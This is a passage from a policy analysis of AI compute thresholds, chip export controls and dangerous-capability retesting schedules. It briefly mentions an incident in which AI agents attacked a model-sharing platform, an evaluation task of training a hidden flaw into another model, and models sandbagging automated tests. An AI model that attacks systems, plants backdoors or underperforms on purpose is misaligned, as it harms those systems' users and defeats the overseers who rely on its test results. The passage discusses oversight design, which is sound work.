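He also argues that models near 10^25 FLOP are too far from the frontier to matter. Four days later, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Some of those models had advanced the frontier, and some had taken much less than 10^26. He attributed a large part of recent gains to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss very capable models.

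Sacks's figure and McCandlish's can both be correct. Some developers may train with 10^27 FLOP while Anthropic gets similar results with less than a tenth of that. In that case, the largest training runs are a poor guide to how much compute a frontier model needs, and some of the best models use less than ten times 10^25 FLOP, not 100 times. A model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, however capable it is. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one model above that threshold, but it would not have to publish the transparency reports required for frontier models for its models below it.

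Still, the disclosure is weak evidence for changing a law. McCandlish gave no compute totals for individual models and didn't explain how he calculated them. A model could fall above or below a threshold depending on whether he counted reinforcement learning (which SB 53 includes), the compute used to generate synthetic data (which the EU includes), or the training of a distilled model's teacher. "Most" also refers to the number of models, and Anthropic's releases include the smaller Haiku and Sonnet lines as well as its largest models.

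Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It wrote the bill that this disclosure supports, and on 19 November it had listed its shares in an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Investors like to hear that a company needs less compute than its rivals. McCandlish says the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently and would have more models newly covered. This makes the claim somewhat more credible, since a company trying only to burden its competitors would prefer a threshold that its own models stayed under. But he acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see its competitors' training figures, so the comparison is a guess.

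McCandlish said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), published by Mission Local, also reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. But the law could have missed it even with a threshold of 10^25, because developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury.

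Regulators can get training-compute totals from developers' records instead of relying on disputed claims. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the compute used in training, and the Commission's AI Office can request it. A US law could impose the same requirement, keep the documentation confidential to protect trade secrets, and set a common method for counting compute. This would settle most of the factual dispute over the totals.

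### What each remedy requires regulators to know

The simplest remedy is to revise the threshold regularly. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, offsets about two years of software progress at 3x a year but only one year at 10x. Regulators therefore have to estimate software progress reasonably well, as well as decide which failure worries them more. They also have to act quickly, because a threshold that takes effect two years after its data were collected is already out of date by a factor of 9 to 100.

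California's procedure is slow for this purpose, and slower than the Commission's delegated acts. The Department of Technology's first report is due by 1 January 2027, with further reports every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department can only make recommendations, which the legislature may ignore. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed this power to address opposition, according to another committee analysis by the California Assembly (2025).

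Letting a regulator move the threshold allows faster updates but is politically difficult, because developers fear that power. thezvi reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that the first analysis he saw of the FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, condemned it partly for giving a regulator that power.

A threshold can also move automatically. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would cover a stable 14 to 16 models a year. Regulators would need to know only the size of the largest run to apply it. The rule would stop a growing number of ordinary models from crossing the threshold, but it would also miss more of the capable ones. If the largest runs are now at 10^27, as Sacks believes, it would cover models above 10^26 and miss most of the Claude models of 2026.

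An effective-compute threshold would correct for software progress, but it requires knowing the rate of that progress, which is the number researchers know least well. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP two years after the base year. If software progress multiplies effective compute by 3 each year, the model's effective compute is 9 × 10^25, just under a threshold of 10^26. If the multiplier is 10, it is 10^27, ten times the threshold. A regulator could not defend either classification in court. An industry-wide average would also be too strict for some developers and too lenient for others, because their methods differ and they keep the best ones secret. If software gains depend on scale, no single multiplier is correct even for one developer.

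A legal limit could use pretraining loss, a model's loss before any post-training, instead of the estimate. Developers can measure it directly, and it reflects both compute and software. But figures published by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggest that such a limit would work badly now. As IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. The limit would catch GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, because pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reasoning training. Kaplan chose this comparison to argue against a competitor's proposal, but the gap is large.

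Capability tests measure what legislators care about, and regulators can use them without knowing anything about compute or software progress. But regulators need tests that reliably detect dangerous abilities, and a way to decide which models to test. Testing every model would be expensive, which is partly why Heim and Koessler recommended the compute filter. Tests also come late. A developer can't know before training whether its model will pass, so it can't plan for the duties in advance, and the model may already be in use inside the company when the results arrive.

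The California Department of Technology has to prefer definitions that developers can apply early, that are simple and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on all three criteria, while capability tests do badly on at least the first two. A law can still use both. The AI Act makes capability the legal test and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations meets it. The Commission can also designate a capable model below that threshold, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to such models. This seems the best existing design for dealing with software progress, although it depends on somebody noticing the model and on the Commission being willing to act.

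Regulators can apply tests of company size using only financial accounts, which auditors already check. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The FRONTIER Act reserves its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenues and AI spending. Software progress does not make these tests outdated, though more companies will meet them through ordinary growth.

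Research spending is a better test than revenue for a law aimed at frontier developers. A well-funded laboratory with no products has no revenue, so it is exempt from the duties SB 53 places on large developers, however advanced its models are. Research spending also covers experiments, which a count of training compute leaves out. If progress now comes mostly from research, a laboratory's research budget is a better guide to whether it will reach the frontier next than the size of any one training run. In November 2026, the experts who advised California's governor recommended a related measure that would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

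But software progress will eventually let small companies make dangerous models, which a size test would miss. Coverage also depends on whether a developer must meet all of a law's tests or only one. Anthropic's proposal requires a developer to meet both the compute threshold and a size test, so it covers efficient training by large companies but not by anyone else. If meeting either test were enough, the law would cover the small developer too, but it would also impose costs on the start-ups Sacks wants to protect.

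California's recommendations go some way towards covering companies below the compute threshold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces baseline standards for all AI companies, along with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Applying all of this to every start-up would impose the burden that Sacks fears. A lighter version could require companies below the threshold to run only a short set of tests for the most dangerous abilities, and apply the expensive duties to those whose models fail. Regulators would need cheap tests that they trust, but they would not need to know how fast software improves.

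## Export controls on AI chips

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China to hold back developers there, whereas a compute threshold lets developers train any model if they accept certain duties. Algorithms and data spread easily, but only a few firms make the best chips, and a government can stop them from selling to particular customers. Economists call such goods excludable. The controls should widen the American lead if compute is the bottleneck for Chinese developers, but they achieve much less if better software can make up for the missing chips.

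### The rules before November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued its first restrictions on AI chips in October 2022. Buyers can get around a limit on the speed of each chip by combining many slower ones. A rule issued in October 2023 therefore added a limit on "performance density", according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The rule also required a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

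In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for allies and small orders (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

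A year later, BIS loosened the controls on older chips, announcing in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. The US government takes 25% of the proceeds, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026). Nvidia still cannot sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

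Chinese companies could apparently rent Blackwells abroad, though. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a January 2025 discussion, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years. That was roughly Meta's worldwide total at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

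### What the limit on rented chips allows

On 19 November 2026, BIS put into force an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by using data centres abroad. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. Exporters must find out who the data centre's customers are, and BIS treats a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

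The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip before Blackwell, has a TPP of 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 Blackwell B200s would exceed the limit.

Dividing the limit by 16 gives the speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. If the chips run at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, they perform

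7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training in 8-bit arithmetic could bring this closer to 5 × 10^24.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A Chinese company renting up to the limit could repeat the run in about four months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. Leading models are at 10^27 FLOP, according to David Sacks, and a run of that size would take more than a century.

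Better software gradually makes the limit less restrictive, as it does a fixed legal threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, in about three and a half years a 90-day run within the limit could match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, that would take just over a year and a half.

The limit applies to each data centre rather than each customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS adds up what all the covered companies receive at one data centre, or at several that share their work "as a unified whole". A company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers, which would be awkward for one large training run but good enough for many experiments or for serving users. It could not just fill a small data centre, because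 a separate control, which BIS says has applied since 2023, covers data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power.

Two other gaps may matter more. National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover chips in data centres inside the United States. Chinese companies can also buy H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, for use in China if BIS grants the licences. BIS's legal authority over rented computing power is also in doubt. It used to advise that such rentals were a service outside its rules, and WilmerHale notes that Congress has not passed a bill meant to give it that authority.

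### How long a lead should last

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of how leaders and followers benefit from cheaper computing and better algorithms:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into FLOP, and f_a converts FLOP into performance. Both improve over time. An export control makes f_h worse for the buyers it targets by making chips more expensive or unavailable, but it has no direct effect on f_a.

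When either function improves, a follower needs less money to reach any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same improvement also produces what they call the performance effect, where everyone gets more from their existing budget. The leader has the largest budget, so it still reaches each new capability first.

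Pilz and colleagues draw their curves only to illustrate the idea and do not estimate a lead in months. The growth rates from earlier sections can supply one. If everyone has the same software,

years behind = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth of the leader's effective compute)

The lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The table assumes that the follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute and that the leader's compute grows 5x a year.

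| | Software progress of 3x a year | Software progress of 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the follower to match today's leader without any more compute | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| Lag if the follower's compute also grows 5x a year | 10 months, and constant | 7 months, and constant |
| Lag after two years if the follower's compute stops growing | 24 months | 17 months |

A lead in any particular capability is temporary because of the access effect, and with a tenfold advantage in compute it lasts one or two years at most. The leader can still stay ahead at the frontier indefinitely because of the performance effect, provided it keeps its advantage in compute. If controls stop the follower's compute from growing, the lag increases by five to seven months every year.

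Export controls are therefore better suited to keeping a country ahead than to keeping a fixed capability out of others' hands. The value of a lead also varies by field. Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader could use its better models to find software vulnerabilities before attackers do, but even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. If performance reaches a ceiling beyond which better models are no more useful, the followers catch up.

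### DeepSeek and the measured lag

DeepSeek's V3 fits the access effect fairly well, although many people took its reported training cost as proof that the controls had failed. GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. V3 did better on most tests with about a third of that amount. Software progress of 3x a year would cut the compute requirement nearly sevenfold in 21 months, so V3 was efficient but did not need an exceptional breakthrough. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. Comparing that figure with an American laboratory's budget is misleading, because OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024 for the final runs of the models it released.

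The company released its next generation, V4, in April 2026. Its developers wrote that it was "3 to 6 months behind" the best models, though ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* judges the gap larger. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models are 6–7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. That figure covers only one field and includes open models from any country, but Chinese developers make many of the strongest. A lag of about half a year seems a fair estimate, though the gap in everyday use may be larger, because a follower can match a leader more easily on well-known tests.

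DeepSeek probably used the best chips to train V4. Training it without them would have been a striking success for software. In November 2026, the research group Unemployment Labs reported traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Before training, a program fills a network with random numbers in a pattern that depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and some of that pattern survives training. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* gives the core counts as 132 for Nvidia's older Hopper generation and 148 or 152 for Blackwell. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* reports that the group tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time.

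The evidence is good on the type of chip but poor on nearly everything else. The traces show which chips created the starting numbers, but the developers could have switched to others for training. The traces also don't show where the chips were, which matters because renting Blackwells abroad was apparently legal at the time, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

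Other reports describe smuggling. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a claim that companies installed chips in data centres abroad, passed an inspection, then dismantled and shipped them to China. A US official told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. Outlook India cites an Epoch AI analysis that found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025.

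Unemployment Labs also estimated, with low confidence, that the developers needed about 12,000 Blackwells in total for five training runs, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000. Financial Express reports that some of the clusters cost roughly $200–300 million each. At $70,000 per chip, that implies about 3,000 to 4,000 chips per cluster, or nine to thirteen times the new limit.

These figures allow a rough check on the lag. At 40% of peak speed, 3,000 B200s would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 75 days, which is a sixth of a frontier run if the frontier is at 10^26 FLOP and a sixtieth if it is at 10^27. The formula then gives a lag of 5 to 18 months. The reported lags are at the bottom of this range or below it, so the Chinese developers may be doing somewhat better than expected from their compute alone, or the frontier may take less compute than Sacks thinks, as Anthropic's disclosure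 about its 2026 models suggests.

### The part played by distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is an obvious way for a lagging developer to do better than one would expect from its compute. The developer benefits from the compute that went into the stronger model without needing that compute itself. Chip controls have no effect on this, because the answers are only text.

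It is hard to say how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from distilling American models. Outsiders can rarely tell from a finished model what it was trained on, particularly since ordinary web text already contains a lot of output from other models, and the developers have little reason to disclose it. Distillation can't account for all of this progress, because a developer that distills still needs a good base model and an efficient way to train it.

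Chinese developers also learn from one another. AI Proem's *DeepSeek's V4 makes Chinese AI labs look like one mega-lab* describes their open releases as shared research. When one company solves a problem, the others can study its model, distil from it and avoid using scarce compute to find the same solution.

Distillation doesn't take a follower beyond the model it learns from, so a country relying on it would stay a short distance behind the leaders as long as they let outsiders use their best models. It would fall further behind if they stopped.

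### Have the controls failed?

Critics of the controls point out that four years after the first ones, Chinese developers release models within about half a year of the frontier, and anyone can download them. They argue that software made up for the restricted chips and that the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on chips from the Chinese electronics company Huawei, and other developers can reuse that work.

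Defenders of the controls answer that the damage occurs mainly outside the final training run. DeepSeek could gather a few thousand chips for three months and still lack compute for experiments, so it would test fewer ideas and find fewer improvements of its own. Serving users also takes chips, and a popular model needs them constantly. AI Proem reports a rumour among Chinese developers that DeepSeek delayed V4 by almost three months to make it work properly on Huawei's chips. If true, the delay could account for at least half of the lag that DeepSeek itself reported. Defenders also expect the next generation of models to need clusters too large to smuggle or rent discreetly.

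The Blackwell finding supports part of each view. *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) notes that it raises questions about the controls, but also about how far China is really catching up if its best developers still depend on Nvidia. The finding is evidence that the controls did not keep the chips away from Chinese developers. It also badly weakens the claim that software made the chips unnecessary, because the models usually offered as proof seem to have used them. The controls have leaked so much that we can learn little from the record so far about what would happen if they worked.

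The November rule could provide a better test. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind the leaders now, and their training compute stops growing while the leaders' keeps rising 5x a year. If both sides have the same software, the lag should reach 11–13 months after one year and 16–20 months after two. If it is still about six months at the end of 2028, software or distillation has made up for the missing compute, and the controls have failed even at what they were meant to do. If it has grown to a year and a half, the controls are holding Chinese developers back.

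The test works only if the compute stops growing. A short lag in models trained on thousands of new Blackwell chips would show that enforcement had failed and leave the larger question open. Researchers can look for the same hardware traces, but only in open-weight models, and developers now have a reason to remove those traces. To tell distillation from independent software progress, researchers could compare the lag behind models that anyone can query with the lag behind models available only to a small group of customers. A much longer lag behind the restricted models would point to distillation.

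### Protecting weights and secrets

Chip controls make models more expensive to train but not to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in a one-terabyte file. Anyone who steals that file gets the result of the whole training run, and the leader loses its advantage in that model regardless of the thief's access to chips. The thief would still need inference compute, but the 750 or so H100s within the new limit have about 60 terabytes of memory, enough for dozens of copies. The harder the controls make training, the more a stolen model is worth. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

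The Diffusion Rule reflected this connection by controlling weights along with chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule formally removed the control on weights. But the November rule also requires a licence for some data centres whose customers train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them. An export licence requirement would not stop someone from stealing weights. Preventing theft depends mostly on how well developers secure their computers and check their staff.

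Rivals can also get around the controls by learning algorithmic secrets. At the growth rates used above, a private method that triples a leader's efficiency adds three to five months to its lead. A rival that learns the method wins those months back without buying any chips. Developers have already become more secretive for commercial reasons. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019, but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023.

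Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than model weights because a useful idea can be short enough to remember, employees change companies, and rivals may find the same method independently, particularly if they learn that it exists. DeepSeek also publishes many of its own methods, so the leading companies may be protecting less than they think. Secrecy also matters less for innovations that depend on scale, since these are less useful to a rival with few chips.

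Governments that push for more secrecy make it harder for regulators to get information they need. Pilz and colleagues say it has become difficult to estimate how efficiently the leading developers use compute, because those developers no longer share even basic details of their models. Regulators need that estimate to judge how quickly a legal threshold, or the 12 million units of the November rule, is going out of date.

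## When developers test a model again for dangerous capabilities

Developers know how much compute and which methods they used to build their models, while regulators have to estimate both. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used this knowledge to plan their safety testing, and each intended to repeat the tests whenever effective compute had grown by a set multiple. Reasoning models then made effective compute much harder to measure, and by 2026 at least Anthropic and OpenAI had replaced the multiple with other rules.

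### Why testing needs a trigger

A multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge takes little effort, but a full assessment takes far longer, partly because testers usually have to fine-tune the model first so that it doesn't refuse the task or use its tools badly. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) describes one such assessment, which tests whether a model could survive on its own in the outside world. The tasks would each take a human expert two to eight hours, and one of them is to train a hidden flaw into another company's language model. The model gets up to ten attempts at each task, and a person reads the transcripts to find out why it failed.

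Developers change their models too often to test for dangerous capabilities after every change. But if a company has promised to pause training before a model becomes too dangerous for its security measures, testing only before release may reveal too late that it should have paused. Anthropic made that promise in 2023. It decided to test after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

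OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, had stricter written terms. It said OpenAI would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including after any "major algorithmic breakthrough" or increase in effective compute of more than 2x. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2024 set the interval at a 6x increase in effective compute.

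Anthropic's rule also used a factor of 6 as a safety margin. The company aimed to design its tests so that a model would fail them while its effective compute was still a sixth of the truly dangerous level. Suppose a model reaches that warning level just after one test. The next test comes when effective compute has grown 4x, which leaves another 1.5x of growth before the model is dangerous. On a cluster of constant size, a training run that reaches this second test on day 60 would reach the dangerous level on day 90, so the testers would have a month to finish while training continued.

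### What the multiple takes for granted

To apply such a rule, a developer has to express software improvements as an equivalent increase in compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 defines effective compute as having grown by a factor of K if the new model improves on the relevant tasks as much as the old model would have with K times the training compute. In practice, a developer could train models of several sizes with the old recipe, plot their scores against compute, and find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score.

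The curve may have no such point, because a model that has learned to use a web browser can do things that a larger model without one can't do at all. If there is a point, its position depends on the test. Redwood Research notes that recent algorithms have brought very large gains in mathematics and competitive programming, but that these gains don't seem to carry over well to other fields. A new model could therefore be 20x ahead of its predecessor in mathematics and 2x ahead in biology. In 2025, Anthropic responded by tracking a weighted mix of datasets, in areas such as coding and science, that were relevant to the dangers it worried about. It called this an open research question and said it might replace the measure.

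Scale-dependent innovations also have no single conversion factor, because, as Epoch AI explains, one exists only if the old and new recipes give parallel curves. If the new recipe's curve is steeper, a developer who measures the gain in small runs will underestimate it for the large model that needs testing.

The safety buffer also works only if capability rises smoothly with effective compute. If an ability appears suddenly between 4x and 5x, a warning test designed to leave a 6x margin leaves almost none. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the rules, which is still on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field had not been explicitly designed to establish the 6x buffer, because it could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods. It relied on rough predictions instead and considered the risk minimal for now, since capabilities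 were improving fairly smoothly, but thought that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The new version of the policy dropped the fixed buffer.

### Gains after pretraining

The early rules measured improvements from fine-tuning and tools in calendar time because nobody knew how to convert them into compute. Anthropic gave this reason in 2025, saying it counted six months of such improvements in calendar time "since we do not yet have a metric" for their effect.

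In a 2023 paper to which Anthropic's policy links, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as better prompting, tool use and choosing the best of several answers. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Most gains matched an increase of more than 5x, and some more than 20x. The techniques also took little compute themselves, with fine-tuning usually using less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer could therefore pass a 4x trigger with a technique that adds very little to its recorded compute.

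Reasoning training made such gains much larger and more frequent. It also made test-set loss, which Anthropic gave in 2023 as an example of a suitable measure of effective compute, less reliable. Redwood Research guesses that o3 improved on o1 mostly through more reasoning training, and that its underlying pretrained model was not much better than o1's. If so, a developer who tracked only pretraining loss would have seen little reason to test o3. Redwood Research lists other improvements that loss can miss, including a better mix of data and better software around the model. It guessed in 2025 that software progress on the tasks people care about was about 4.5x a year, compared with 3x when measured by loss.

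How much a model seems to have advanced since its last full test depends on how the developer counts progress. In a hypothetical release, the developer has increased total training compute 1.5x since that test, including the compute for reasoning training. Better pretraining methods have the same effect as another 1.5x increase in compute. Reasoning training has the effect of a further 10x increase, roughly what Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 for early reasoning models on some benchmarks.

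| What the developer counts | Growth since the last full test | Test due at 2x (OpenAI)? | Test due at 4x (Anthropic)? | Test due at 6x (Google DeepMind)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 1.5x | No | No | No |
| The same, plus better pretraining | 2.25x | Yes | No | No |
| The same, plus reasoning training | 22.5x | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At the recent growth rate of 5x a year, physical compute would take almost two years to grow 22.5x. In this example, the developer gets an equivalent gain in one release, but only the last method of counting reaches the 4x threshold for a new test.

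With a rough estimate of the reasoning gain, the developer can decide that a test is due under the 4x rule, but can't know whether it comes in time. Any gain above about 1.8x is enough to require a test, so the tenfold estimate could be five times too high and the model would still need testing. If reasoning training is worth 2x, effective compute has grown 4.5x and the model is still within the 6x margin, but if it is worth 10x, the model may have gone from harmless to well past the dangerous level between two tests.

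### The budget for each test

Reasoning models do better with more inference compute, whether they use it to think longer or to make more attempts, so a test score depends on both the model and how much compute the testers gave it.

Anthropic's 2023 protocol allowed about $1,000 of inference per attempt, which Anthropic considered roughly the cost of eight hours of a human expert's work. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and reached the warning level if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks. The table shows how a model would do if each attempt at each of these tasks had an independent 5% chance of success.

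| Attempts per task | Maximum cost for five tasks | Chance of passing a given task | Chance of reaching the warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 (the 2023 protocol) | $50,000 | 40% | 32% |
| 100 | $500,000 | 99% | Almost certain |

The model is the same in every row, but it looks safe with one attempt per task and dangerous with a hundred. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason, so extra attempts probably help less than the table shows. How much they help also depends on whether an attacker can recognise a success. A hacker can see at once whether an attack on a computer worked, so a hundred attempts help a lot, but someone trying to make a biological weapon may have to test each set of instructions in a laboratory.

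A testing budget that looks generous now will also become less generous as models get more efficient to run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimate that running efficiency improves 3x a year. At that rate, the $500,000 of attempts in the last row would cost about $56,000 two years later, close to the price of the standard test today. Anthropic recognized part of this problem when it said that testers should raise the budget to allow for known improvements in inference that they had not yet implemented.

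Testers can also fail to use techniques that already exist. Anthropic's review of its first year found that some tests had lacked basic ones such as chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out intermediate steps, and best-of-N, where it produces several answers and keeps the best. Both improve results by using more inference compute. The company wrote that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. But in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the 2024 changes, a member of its alignment stress-testing team wrote that the tests had significantly underestimated the models. The team member added that the models were so far below the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have changed the outcome. As models approach the thresholds, better testing becomes more likely to change it.

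OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing models with the highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, and reassesses its tests as techniques improve. A model may therefore need testing again even if nobody has changed it. A rule that triggers retesting when training compute grows by a set multiple would miss this, because a model's training compute stays the same once training is over.

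### What replaced the multiples

Anthropic kept the 4x trigger in its 2024 revision but extended the three-month interval to six. Its last round of tests had been three days late, and it had found that the shorter interval made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. The revision also let the company skip the full assessment if a preliminary one found that neither trigger was met. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that the company promised only to make this preliminary check "routinely", which is weaker than a promise of full tests at least every six months.

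The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July no longer includes the 4x trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with test results for all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The changelog describes the 2026 version only as a comprehensive rewrite, but it explains the 2024 changes in detail. One of those explanations, Anthropic's finding that specific testing methods can go out of date as research advances, fits the 4x trigger well.

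OpenAI's 2025 framework replaces the 2x rule with a list of what to test. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agent, including one used only inside the company, that substantially advances what AI can do. It also covers major changes to how an existing model is deployed, and any distilled model or minor update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It therefore runs a set of automated tests on every covered model, and its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can ask for slower investigations by experts. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

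These rules cover changes that don't show up in a compute count, such as a new tool or the release of a model's weights. They also don't require the developer to decide whether reasoning training was worth a 2x or a 10x increase in compute. If automated tests are cheap enough to run on every new model, developers have little need for a separate rule about when to run them, and the results are better evidence than effective compute that a model needs a full assessment.

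But the new rules are harder to check from outside. An auditor with access to a developer's records could confirm that physical training compute had grown 4x without the developer running a test. Under the new rules, Anthropic itself decides whether a model is "significantly more capable", and it has to know a good deal about the model's abilities to do so. Its broader recommendations have a similar problem. They rely on developers making a strong argument for safety, and the company acknowledges that people may disagree widely about what a good argument is.

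A fixed testing schedule is easy to check, but it allows more change between tests when progress is fast. Training compute is growing 5x a year, and Ho's range for software progress is 2x to 50x a year. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows between 1.8x and 4x in three months, and between 3x and 16x in six. Testing every three months would keep growth within Anthropic's old limit across that range, but testing every six months would do so only if software progress is no faster than about 3x a year. METR measured a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, which means that six months now bring about as much progress as eleven months used to. Anthropic's separate analyses should catch the largest jumps between reports, if the company recognises them.

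A model might perform worse in an automated test than it would in real use, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and lists as an area for research. But it can't change the number of FLOP in its training records. It would therefore make sense to keep physical compute as a backup trigger, alongside the tests and the calendar. A large increase in compute would then require a full assessment even if the automated tests showed nothing new, and the developer wouldn't have to convert the compute figure. This backup would have missed the hypothetical reasoning model above, so it could not replace the other triggers.

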